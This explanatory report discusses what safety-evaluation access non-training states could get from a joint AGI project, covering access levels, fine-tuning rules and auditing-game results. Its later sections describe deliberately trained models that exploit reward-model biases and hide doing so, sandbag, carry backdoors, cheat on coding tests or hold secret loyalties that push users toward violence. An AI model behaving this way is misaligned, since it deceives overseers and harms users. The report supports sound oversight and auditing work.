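# Safety research access for states that join a joint AGI project without the right to train its models

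## What would states without training rights be asking for?

In a joint AGI project, several governments together sponsor and oversee the building of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the useful intellectual work that people do. Under several designs, an inner group of governments directs the training of the project's models, while other states promise not to train comparable ones and receive something in return. Training uses vast amounts of computation to set a model's weights, the numbers that determine what it can do. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. An outer-tier state is one that belongs to such an arrangement, or stays in good standing with it, but has no right to train. To judge the project's safety for themselves, scientists from an outer-tier state would need safety research access, meaning access to the models,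 their internals or the project's records.

No joint AGI project exists. The closest is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a research laboratory that seven European states and the European Commission launched on 2 December 2026. The Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) names Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland as its initiators. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027. EFAI will work on frontier models, the most capable of their time, but its purpose is to make Europe less reliant on American and Chinese suppliers, not to get the rest of the world to stop training.

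Two other ventures of 2026 are not laboratories for building AGI, though they are easy to mistake for a joint project. In October, the United States and 16 other countries endorsed a "Super Intelligence" initiative, which concerns faster scientific discovery, researchers' access to computing and new ways of funding science, according to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026). In July, 29 countries signed a treaty to set up an intergovernmental AI body, as Stan (2026) reported in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*. The only evidence of what outer-tier states would receive comes from draft designs and a few historical precedents.

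### Why the designers limit training

The most concrete of these drafts is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The paper argues that the project should hold at least a short-term monopoly on AGI development. Its main concern is an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that capabilities leap ahead within months. A developer with no close rival could slow down more easily during such a period, and the paper treats the ability to stop, even for only some months, as very valuable. A monopoly would also make the weights easier to protect and let the project ban especially dangerous uses outright.

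Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and leading companies, and considers the interests of states that already regulate AI. These states would not want large training runs to take place elsewhere without safeguards, because an unsafe or badly secured system could damage them too. They also would not tolerate a "compute haven", the AI equivalent of a tax haven, that undercut their own rules.

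Many states would give up little by promising not to train, since they could not do it anyway. Forethought's author expects the largest training run to cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the United States' share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%. However, it argues that mid-sized economies could build competitive models if they pooled their chips, money and talent. For those economies the promise is a real concession, so they have more reason to ask for something in exchange, and more bargaining power.

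### Why a state would not simply take the project's word

A state that stops training still faces the risk. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) observe in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that accidents and misuse cross borders, so states will feel the effects of capabilities that others develop. Belfield's argument about compute havens applies equally to the project itself, which for Kenya or Brazil is a large training run outside their jurisdiction.

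The promise does weaken the state's ability to check the project's claims. The state has no comparable model to test them against, and over time it may lose the engineers who know how such models behave. The project's monopoly removes the competitive pressure that leads developers to cut corners, but it also removes the rival laboratory that might have spotted a mistake. Forethought's draft acknowledges that a multinational project could be more bureaucratic than an American one, and lists incompetence leading to an AI takeover among the possible results. These risks give an outer-tier government good reason to want its own scientists to examine the project's models.

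The other reason is dependence. Abecassis and colleagues describe a choice between dependency, in which a state adopts foreign systems and their owners can exploit it, and weakness, in which it doesn't adopt them and falls behind. An episode in June 2026, recounted by the think tank Brookings, showed the risk of dependency. A US export-control directive required the company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. The directive covered a company's products, but a project with half its data centres in the United States would be exposed to the same kind of order.

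### What the Forethought draft gives to whom

The draft proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", with a structure borrowed from the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network in the 1960s. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of advanced chips. The draft leaves Taiwan out of this group to make Chinese membership more likely. Other governments and large companies could buy equity and join as non-founding members. The plan would class non-members as either in good standing or not.

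| Group | What it accepts | What it receives | Stated right to evaluate models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding members | Contributions in money or kind; no frontier training without the project's approval | Votes, profits and frontier chips; a share of the data centres; access to kill switches; part of the encrypted weights | None |
| Non-founding member states | The same contributions and limit on training | Votes and profits according to equity; frontier chips | None |
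| Non-members in good standing | No unapproved frontier training; no cyberattacks or other aggression against members | Cheap restricted API access; trade in AI products; a share of equity and of newly valuable resources; commitments to respect their sovereignty | None |
| Countries not in good standing | Nothing | Exclusion from AI-related trade | None |

The limit on training starts at 10²⁷ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps performed in a training run. That is fifty times Belfield's figure of 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The project could move the threshold as algorithms improve. Members also need approval to train above it, and must accept oversight to verify that they are not giving a model the ability to automate AI research in any meaningful way. One or more companies would build the project's own models under contract. Founding members therefore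 would not each run a laboratory, but unlike states in the outer tier, they would have control over the project's laboratory.

An API lets an outsider send inputs to a model and receive its outputs. Under the draft treaty, non-members in good standing could buy API access to models that the project had already chosen to open up. This access is useful to customers, but apart from its restrictions, it has two defects for a state that wants to judge safety. It begins only after the project has decided to release the model, too late for the state's findings to inform that decision. It also excludes models that the project keeps for internal use, which may be the most capable ones and, during an intelligence explosion, the ones that do the research on their successors.

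The treaty's remaining terms do not fill the gap. The treaty defines a safe model as one that has undergone extensive testing to minimise the risk of losing control of it, but no clause assigns the testing to anyone outside the project. The kill switches and divided weights are meant to stop the United States from seizing the project, so they protect founding members from one another. The sovereignty commitments would restrain governments from using AI against their neighbours, but they would not protect anyone from a model that its owners cannot control. A non-member must also *verifiably* have refrained from large training runs, while the project does not have to give it comparable proof in return.

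It would be unfair to read this as a refusal. The author calls the draft "almost certainly off-base in the specifics", and Forethought presents *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) as work in progress that it does not plan to pursue further. According to a companion note in the series, countries outside the project should receive major benefits and credible reassurances about their sovereignty. A right to evaluate models would fit that aim rather well, since reassurances that nobody can check are not very credible.

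The Intelsat precedent also points towards more openness than the draft provides. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) records that members of the satellite organisation received free access to all inventions, technical data and information, besides service and a return on their capital. The AGI draft includes no equivalent benefit, even for members. The obvious reason is that a limit on training is meant to contain technical information about how to build AGI. But customers of an AGI project need technical information more than Intelsat's members did, because they cannot tell from good service that the model is safe, whereas a satellite customer could tell whether the telephone line worked.

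### What other designs offer

One of the four possible institutions that Ho and colleagues describe, an AI Safety Project, would separate safety research from development altogether. It would be on the scale of the particle physics laboratory CERN, with its own computing power and engineers, and would recruit leading researchers. States that build no models could send scientists to it, and its safety findings would be public. This comes closer to what an outer-tier state needs than anything in the Forethought draft, but the project would need developers to agree to give it access to their models. Ho and colleagues expect developers to hesitate, because researchers with access might copy a model or learn how to replicate it, and they suggest restricting membership as one remedy. The states that developers trust least would then be the first to lose their seats. The project's purpose is also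 to advance safety research in general, not to certify a particular model before a particular release.

Belfield's closest analogy for an allied partnership is the F-35 fighter programme. Its partner countries fall into three tiers, which reflect how much they pay, how much technology they receive, what subcontracts they can bid for and how early they get the aircraft. Such tiers would be a poor fit for safety research access, because a country's exposure to an AGI accident does not depend on its contribution to the budget.

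In the open global investment model, one or more companies, rather than an intergovernmental project, would develop AGI under a host government's rules. Investors worldwide, including foreign governments, would buy shares. A state that develops no AGI itself could vote its shares, regulate the products within its borders and press the host government through diplomacy. It would not have to give up training models. However, shares alone would not give it the right to test a model, and the host government could still block a sale or an export.

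*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a fourth approach, in which the United States and China lead a coalition that halts progress towards AI far beyond human ability instead of pursuing it jointly. Verification is central to this agreement, unlike the Forethought draft. The agreement accommodates information gathering by all members and supports independent checking by the two leading powers in particular. Smaller states receive other inducements. The governance team at MIRI, the research institute behind the proposal, mentions supervised use of the coalition's computing clusters and access to safe applications. Members verify that nobody is training a forbidden model, which is simpler than checking whether a permitted one is safe.

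### Knowledge, proof and a say

"Access" can stand for three different wants, and a state that negotiates without separating them may come away with the wrong one.

A state without training rights may want to understand the risk. A ministry that must decide whether hospitals can rely on the project's models, or a cyber-defence agency preparing in case the weights are stolen, needs a sound estimate of what the models can do and how they fail. A few scientists with security clearance could provide this estimate confidentially.

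A state that is given access in confidence will find it harder to get proof it can show its public. A government that has told its parliament it will not build AGI has to explain why its trust in those who do is justified, and for that it needs publishable evidence from people whom citizens regard as independent. States that don't develop AGI may have an advantage as evaluators, and the Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for funding proposals, names middle powers as possible third-party evaluators. The Forethought draft reserves a tenth of the project's equity for countries in good standing, which would weaken that advantage somewhat because each evaluating state would profit from the success of what it evaluated.

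These two aims conflict. The deeper the access, the more secrecy the project will demand, and the less the scientists can say afterwards. A state could end up well informed but unable to convince anyone, or it could end up with a published certificate based on shallow tests.

A say in decisions is a separate request, because neither a confidential estimate nor a public report entitles a state to delay a release. In the Forethought draft, members decide when to deploy a model, and their votes are weighted by equity. The draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, but does not make clear whether the equity it reserves for non-members carries any vote. Having a say also does not guarantee knowledge of the model. A non-founding member could vote on deploying a model that its own scientists had never examined, and a founding member could hold a kill switch without the evidence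 it needs to decide when to use it.

Governments have begun to ask for all three, though from companies rather than a joint project. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that in September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing before release and assessment by outside experts with sufficient access. They wanted every region to have access to trusted evaluation, and proposed that UN members consider a new body that would verify compliance and convene states when AI crossed agreed thresholds. The signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia and the Netherlands, four of the nine states that the Forethought draft would place in the inner tier. The United States, which would hold a majority of the votes in that project, did not sign.

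## Which kinds of access can be given without the power to train?

A project can let outside scientists do most of what safety research requires while the weights stay on its own computers. The hard case is fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a small amount of data. Testers use it to bring out abilities that don't show up in ordinary questioning, but it is also a form of the training that outer-tier states have promised to give up.

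Most work on this subject concerns outside testing of company models. Nobody has tried these arrangements in a joint AGI project, where the technical operations would be the same but the politics would differ.

### Using a model without holding it

In *Structured Access* (2022), Shevlane points out that a model is both a file that people can copy and a tool that people can use. A developer that hands over the file cannot take it back or control who gets it next. Under what Shevlane calls structured access, the developer keeps the file and lets others use the model on set conditions, which can permit some uses and not others. OpenAI gave an early example with GPT-3, which approved customers used through an API. The company could block anyone who broke its rules.

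Structured access has two kinds of controls. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop a user from bypassing the use controls by altering the model or building a copy. The second kind matters more for an outer-tier state because it corresponds to the state's promise not to train.

An ordinary commercial interface is too narrow for much safety research. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed 66 safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers to find out what access researchers needed. None of the 25 papers that tried to explain a model's inner workings relied on an API alone. Most of the researchers behind those papers worked for the model's developer or downloaded an open model. Of the 15 papers that measured what models can do or how safely they behave, five used only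 an API. Bucknall and Trager recommended "research APIs" that would also let trusted outsiders fine-tune models, see more than the final text, and keep working on one version after newer ones came out.

Such an interface could also return activations, the numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes an input. The scientist submits a prompt and names the layers of interest. The project's server runs the model and sends back the activations at those layers, and the weights never leave the server. Scientists often use activations to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts something about the input or the model's behaviour. Bucknall and Trager note that the scientist may not need to see the activations for this, so the project could disclose even less by training the probe on its own server and reporting only the probe's accuracy.

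A fine-tuning job can follow the same pattern. The scientist uploads examples and settings, the server uses them to train a copy of the model, and the scientist gets a login to query the altered copy. OpenAI has sold fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 this way.

More unusual experiments need more flexibility. Shevlane suggests that a researcher could upload an analysis program for the developer to run. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) describes a refinement in which testers develop their methods on a mock model they can fully access, then submit them to run on the real one. The paper calls an interface that can run any such procedure without exposing the weights "de facto white-box access". Casper and colleagues thought designing one was still an open research problem, partly because some combinations of results would let the recipient reconstruct the weights.

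### What a visiting scientist could find out

With black-box access, a scientist sends inputs and reads outputs. A script can send thousands of variations of a question and measure how often the model gives dangerous help. If the scientist can also read the model's written reasoning, it may show whether the model lacked the answer or had it and withheld it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, since it yields concrete evidence about the system under test. A dangerous answer shows that the danger exists, but no set of questions can cover every possible input, so getting no dangerous answers is much weaker evidence that the model is safe.

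*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) includes several things under black-box access that customers rarely get. Among them are a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, and the ability to switch off the filters that screen inputs and outputs. Testing with every safeguard on shows how well the released product protects the public, while asking the same questions with the safeguards off shows what a thief, or a user who had defeated them, could get from the model. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors need such versions to estimate an upper limit on the risk.

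Grey-box access adds some internal information. A language model writes by giving a probability to each possible next word, or fragment of a word, and then picking one. A black-box tester sees only the pick. A tester who also sees the probabilities needs fewer runs for a reliable estimate, and may discover that the correct answer was a close second every time, so the model's low score understated its knowledge. Charnock and colleagues also count fine-tuning on the tester's own data as grey-box access. This lets the tester measure how much more dangerous the model would become after a little extra training, which anyone who stole the weights could do.

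White-box access exposes all of a model's internals, and its main advantage is that it can provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by echoing their politics. A black-box tester can only look for flattery in conversations, while a white-box tester can train a probe to detect the user's politics from the model's activations. If the probe fails, the model is less likely to be adjusting its answers to the user's politics, even in conversations that nobody has tried.

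White-box access also allows other operations. Gradients measure how a small change in one part of the computation would affect the result, and scientists use them to search systematically for inputs that defeat the safeguards. Scientists can also switch off part of the network, which is called ablation, to test whether a behaviour depends on it. They can fine-tune the model towards a goal they design themselves, instead of only supplying examples to imitate. Several of these methods belong to interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Bucknall and Trager's interviewees expected interpretability to be valuable for safety testing if it matured, but they disagreed about how attainable that was.

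Researchers define these labels differently. Casper and colleagues class fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues class the simpler form of it as grey-box. A taskforce at RUSI, a British defence think tank, adapted Charnock and colleagues' scheme in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), but moved the model's raw written reasoning from the lowest access level to the middle one. A treaty that granted "grey-box access" without defining it could therefore either allow a state to fine-tune models or prevent it, so negotiators would do better to list the permitted operations.

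### Information, time and the three levels

Charnock and colleagues' scheme has three dimensions: access to the model, information about the model, and time. The information covers the model's training data, the settings and tools it runs with, the developer's own test results and its safety measures.

Information about a model can change how scientists interpret a test result. Bucknall and Trager describe an author who attributed a model's odd behaviour to a particular training method, and learned after publication that the developer had not used it. The project could share some of this information without sharing all of it. For training data, it could list the topics it left out, or answer a limited number of queries about whether a given passage was in the data. For internal tests, it could give a yes-or-no statement or the full reports. The evaluation group METR once received a statement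 from OpenAI that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results. The statement was better than nothing, but METR had to take it on trust.

Scientists can compare intermediate checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, to see when an ability appeared and whether later safety training removed it or only taught the model to refuse. GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* recommends letting outsiders study how a model develops during training, as DeepMind did with its game-playing system AlphaZero.

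Outsiders could also be given checkpoints before a model is finished. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft from MIRI, would require states to supply checkpoints from larger permitted training runs when the coalition's technical body requests them. That body could also order a state to pause a run that showed worrying capabilities. An individual outer-tier state would therefore depend on the technical body to act.

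Charnock and colleagues combine the three dimensions into access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| | AL1: black-box, minimal information | AL2 adds: grey-box, substantial information | AL3 adds: white-box, comprehensive information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Prompts and outputs; written reasoning; checkpoints; helpful-only versions; filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the tester's data; output probabilities; control over how the model picks words; filter responses | Activations and gradients; fine-tuning towards a goal the tester defines; the filters themselves |
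| Information | Sensitive topics included in or left out of training data; basic instructions given to the model; statements about internal tests; details of safeguards | Detailed internal test methods; tool and data connections; settings used when the model runs | Breakdown of datasets; full internal test reports and transcripts; safety training data; rules on staff access |
| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |

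The 20-day figure comes from the EU's code of practice for AI developers. Companies have often given less. For example, outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model, had about a week. Charnock and colleagues think companies could already offer AL2. They reported in January 2026 that outside evaluators had not piloted white-box access on a closed model, so AL3 is still largely a proposal.

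More access of one kind only partly makes up for less of another. Output probabilities save time because testers need fewer runs, but a tester with three days can use little of a thousand pages of documentation. Some faults, such as a backdoor that a hidden trigger sets off, are very hard to find from outside even with the full training data.

### One question at three levels

Suppose an outer-tier state wants to know whether the project's next model could help an unskilled person make a biological weapon. The released version will refuse every relevant request.

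At AL1, the state's scientists question the helpful-only version with the filters off. Suppose it answers 30 of 100 questions correctly, and a specialist would answer 70. The project has told them that it left certain virology sources out of the training data, which could explain the low score. But the scientists may also have prompted the model badly, or it may have performed below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Comparing checkpoints helps a little. If an earlier one scored 50, later training lowered the score but may not have removed the knowledge.

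AL2 lets the scientists test these explanations. The probabilities show that on many of the failed questions the right answer was a close second. The scientists then fine-tune a copy on a few hundred solved problems and test it on new ones. If its score jumps to 65, the first result was badly misleading. A few hundred problems are unlikely to teach the model a specialism, but the scientists can check whether the examples taught it something new by tuning another copy on unrelated problems. They can also read how the project ran its own tests to see whether it made the same mistake.

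If the score stays at 30, AL3 becomes more important. The scientists can train probes to test whether the model's activations distinguish correct from incorrect laboratory advice even when its answers do not. They can also tune a copy using an objective designed to counter sandbagging, and search the training data for virology papers that the project's filter missed. If they find nothing, the state has far stronger evidence that the capability is absent than it had at AL1, though still not proof.

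AL1 might be enough for a state that finds a high score, because the high score is already a warning. A state that wants to rely on a low score needs at least AL2, which requires permission to fine-tune.

### How a treaty could permit fine-tuning for tests

MIRI's draft agreement counts post-training, the stage that includes fine-tuning, among the methods used to create frontier models, but excludes methods that do not change a model's parameters (its weights), such as prompting. This distinction would settle most cases. Reading probabilities, activations and gradients is not training, and neither is switching off part of the network during a test (ablation), since the stored weights stay the same. The RUSI scheme, however, groups temporary changes to activations with fine-tuning as "write" access. A treaty that barred write access in that sense would needlessly rule out ablation.

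Computation is the easiest part of fine-tuning to limit. MIRI's draft would ban post-training runs above 10²³ operations, which would leave ample room for tests. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (word fragment) of data. By that rule, fine-tuning a trillion-parameter model on ten million tokens would take 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a thousandth of the limit.

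*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of eight proposals for international AI agreements, lists only MIRI's as having a strict numerical limit on post-training. Under European law, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's legal duties only if it uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For a model trained with 10²⁷ operations, that threshold is over three thousand times MIRI's limit, which would be far too loose as a limit on development.

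A limit on computation alone would not be enough, because small runs can also serve development. A state could use its testing allowance to adapt the model for its own industry or army, or divide a large run into many small ones. What happens to the tuned model afterwards is a more useful way to distinguish testing from development.

A treaty could let scientists fine-tune models only on the project's machines, only to answer a stated safety question, and only up to a total limit for each model. The tuned copy would stay on those machines, and the project would delete it after the test. The scientists would keep a record of their data and settings so that another team could repeat the work. The treaty would also need to cap how many questions they could ask the copy, because answers collected in bulk can be used to train a rival model.

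Who approves each test matters as much as these limits. MIRI's draft lets its technical body make exceptions for safety evaluations, but the United States and China could each veto them. In Shevlane's account, the developer vets proposed modifications. In a joint project, that would let the inner-tier states block a test that might embarrass them. Casper and colleagues suggest that someone should adjudicate when a developer objects to a request, and Brundage and colleagues call for rapid, independent mediation. Disputes must be settled quickly because a two-week dispute would use up at least half of a 20-day evaluation. It would be better for outer-tier states if tests within the agreed limits went ahead unless an independent panel stopped them within a day or two.

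Each side would want to check on the other. If inspectors suspected a state of tuning a model on its own hardware, they could measure the hardware's electricity use. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used the power draw of a single chip to distinguish training, including fine-tuning, from other work with 97% accuracy. The state would want to know that the project had run the job the state submitted, which the system in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) is meant to let a client verify.

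### Remote, on-site and resident scientists

Remote access is the easiest to share widely. A state's whole team can take part without travelling, and a state with only two or three qualified people can work with its neighbours. It suits black-box and grey-box testing. However, the project controls the connection, and a host government can interfere with it, as the suspension of Anthropic's models showed. The project could also see the test questions and train the next model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues recommend test environments that the developer cannot observe. Secure enclaves, which are sealed-off areas of a chip, are one way to build them.

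At a supervised site, scientists work in a secure room on the project's premises. Casper and colleagues expect this to be more flexible and efficient than an interface, with little risk that the model leaks. They cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. Those inspectors work for the agency rather than their home governments, so letting a state send its own scientists would go beyond the nuclear precedent.

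MIRI's draft offers a possible model for on-site access. Staff of the technical body could review training code and data on site, with a log of what they opened, but inspectors could not take storage devices or data away. This may be the only arrangement a cautious project would accept for white-box work. However, the project would still control who gets in, and export controls may restrict what foreign nationals can see once inside.

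Resident scientists would stay for months or years. The best guide to what they could add is a scale by Brundage and colleagues, separate from AL1 to AL3, for how far an audit's conclusions can be trusted. At the lowest level, auditors have a few weeks, typically with API access. They take most of what the company tells them at face value and cannot detect undisclosed models. Two levels up, auditors work continuously for several years, with access to staff, decisions, internal messages and records of computing use. They could then expose most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs. Brundage and colleagues consider this very difficult today and estimate its cost at several million dollars a year, compared with $300,000 to $600,000 for the lowest level.

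Residents could be worth the extra cost for an AGI project, because a visitor tests only the model that the project presents, while a resident can find out what else is running. That includes the models that the project keeps for its own research and may replace every few weeks. But a resident also learns a good deal about how the project trains its models, knowledge that an outer-tier state has agreed not to use. The project would therefore accept only a few residents, and most states would have to share them. Other scientists could run routine tests remotely and do white-box work at a supervised site, and the shared residents would tell them which models to ask for.

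## How much more do auditors find with deeper access?

Researchers compare levels of access with auditing games. One team trains a flaw into a model, and a second team, not knowing what the flaw is, looks for it with whatever access the rules allow. In the games of 2025 and 2026, auditors gained most from searching the training data and from fine-tuning the model. Tools for studying a model's internals helped less often and sometimes misled them. All of these games used company models or openly available ones, so they show what each kind of access can reveal but don't show what access a joint project would agree to.

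### A model with a hidden objective

In March 2025, Anthropic researchers led by Samuel Marks asked four teams to find out what was wrong with a model. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found its hidden objective. The fourth team had only API access and did not find it.

The objective involved reward models, which score a language model's answers during training in place of human judgement. Reward models have biases, and a language model can learn to exploit them instead of giving good answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), which later reused the test model, describes how Marks's group planted this objective in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, a small Anthropic model. The group first trained it on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which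 listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and conceal that it was doing so.

An auditor who can only talk to such a model may well notice the chocolate, but will find it much harder to discover the reason, because the model has learned to hide it. The training documents state the reason outright, and anyone who searches them for "reward model" will soon find the Oxford study.

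Since only one team worked through an API, bad luck or less skill could also explain its failure. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence that questioning alone is not enough in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They rebuilt the test model from Llama 3.3, an open model, and had an AI interrogator question it in 100 conversations. The interrogator often got the model to reveal its objective before the model was trained to conceal it, but almost never afterwards, even when the interrogator already knew the objective.

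Two less direct tricks also failed on the rebuilt model: having it write the user's next message, and having it continue a text about an assistant with strange habits. The second had drawn out information about the biases in 11.4% of attempts on Marks's original model. How much an auditor learns from questioning therefore depends on how thoroughly someone has trained the model to resist it.

### Searching the data or reading the internals

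The three successful teams had both weights and data, so their success does not show which mattered more. Their interpretability tool was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable theme. But the autoencoder had been trained on the invented documents.

Access to the training data proved important when Anthropic replaced the human teams with AI agents. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the agents could win the game with a sparse autoencoder trained on that data, but failed with one trained on other text. The autoencoder may have worked mainly as an indirect way to search the data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that earlier success at the game "crucially relied on training data access". On that evidence, a state that received the weights without the data might have done little better than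 the API team.

A newer tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), improves the state's chances somewhat. It consists of two more copies of the model. One turns an activation into text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. The two are trained together to rebuild activations accurately, so the text has to carry the information the activation held. When an auditor applied an NLA to the test model's chocolate-filled recipes, some of the passages it produced described the chocolate as exploiting a known reward model bias.

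Without any training data, an AI auditor in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of its attempts when it had an NLA, and in less than 3% when it had only other interpretability tools. A state could repeat the audit. Ten independent attempts at 12% each would have about a 72% chance of producing at least one correct report, but the state would still have to recognise it among the wrong ones.

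NLAs have other drawbacks. Their explanations sometimes contain made-up details, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes and checks them by other means. Results also depend on the choice of layer. Explanations from NLAs trained on a later layer of the test model included individual biases but never connected them to reward models. Building an NLA also requires training two copies of the target model, which takes much broader rights than reading activations.

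Auditors can also search the wrong data. In the tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, auditors who could search only the early training data, which contained the invented documents, did better than auditors who could search all the training data. When the later data was available, the AI auditor spent most of its effort on it, apparently because it assumed that misbehaviour starts in the final stages of training. A project could exploit the same assumption by giving outsiders access to its safety-training data but not to the much larger set of early training data.

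Training data also helped auditors detect secret loyalties, which an outer-tier state has particular reason to fear. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained open models of three sizes to favour one politician. The models behaved normally unless a user held extreme views that would benefit the politician if acted on. They then usually encouraged the user to act, even violently. Five standard black-box techniques never detected the loyalty, even when auditors knew what would trigger it. When auditors knew which politician to ask about, the best technique detected it in 17% of attempts on one model and less often on the others.

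Lamerton and Roger then had an AI monitor read 100 random conversations from the training data and rate how worrying they were. When one in eight training conversations promoted the loyalty, seven of the sampled conversations received the highest rating, and five of those promoted it. When one in 32 did, three received the highest rating, and one of those promoted it. These numbers are tiny, but a single suspicious conversation gives an auditor something to investigate.

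A random sample of the training data would miss anything much rarer. Lamerton and Roger cite research in which about 250 documents were enough to plant a simpler backdoor during a model's initial training, and a state would have to scan or search all the training data to find them. They also warn that an attacker could write training data that looks harmless to the monitor. They ran no white-box tests, so it is unknown whether examining the models' internals would have revealed the loyalty.

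### What helped an investigator on 56 models

A game with one test model cannot show whether a tool works in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models for *AuditBench*, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours. The behaviours range from constant flattery to a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained every model not to admit to its behaviour, using a stronger method on half of them.

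The auditor was an AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and most configurations gave it one additional tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each audit, and the audit succeeded if any of them described the behaviour. The researchers ran 16 audits for each model and tool.

| Investigator's tools | What the additional tool does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
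| Chat only | None | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | Has the model continue raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | Has the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | Writes the beginning of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Petri | Supplies conversations from an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Adjusts activations to make answers more honest | 22.3% |

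The three best tools are all black-box. "Scaffolded" means a second AI model wrote many varied prompts for the technique and returned all the answers to the investigator. Without scaffolding, the same techniques did no better than chat. The investigator never used plain text completion in two thirds of the audits that offered it.

The researchers also tested five white-box tools. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger concealment training, they lowered it by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points. Honesty steering reduced success the most, because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have and the investigator wasted effort pursuing those false leads.

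Interpretability made a clear difference in some cases, such as a bias against AI regulation that appeared only when specific laws came up. In the easiest version of the model with this bias, the investigator found it in one audit out of 16 using chat alone. Sparse autoencoders raised this to eight because they showed features related to regulation, so the investigator knew what to ask about. Activation oracles, which are models that answer questions about another model's activations, raised it to 14. However, two of the scaffolded black-box tools reached 15.

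Another behaviour was giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and none of the white-box tools helped to find it. Using scaffolded user sampling, the investigator found it in 14 or 15 of 16 audits on models with the weaker concealment training. When the investigator made the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which suggested what to test.

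Good evidence did not always lead to a correct guess. For a model that cheated on programming tasks by writing the expected test answers into its code, the sparse autoencoder pointed to competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about coding and missed the cheating. A human expert might have made better use of the same evidence, so AuditBench may understate how useful white-box tools are to experts. Its results are a fair guide to what a state would get from these tools if it had few interpretability specialists and relied on AI agents for most of the work.

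The hardest models to audit had learned from conversations and had the stronger concealment training. Across all tools, the investigator succeeded in only 22.2% of audits of these models, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. A state auditing a model like these would probably not find the flaw with any type of access that AuditBench tested.

Some newer tools rely on fine-tuning. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned about 600 copies of a model, each with a known behaviour, and then trained a small add-on that made all the copies describe what they had learned. An auditor can attach the add-on to another version of the same model and ask about its behaviour. On AuditBench, the method reached 59%, against 53% for the next-best tool in their comparison and 44% for the best earlier white-box tool. Its lead over black-box tools may be smaller,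 since AuditBench reports 58% for one of them, scaffolded text completion. A treaty that allowed only a handful of fine-tuning jobs per model would rule this method out, even though each job is small.

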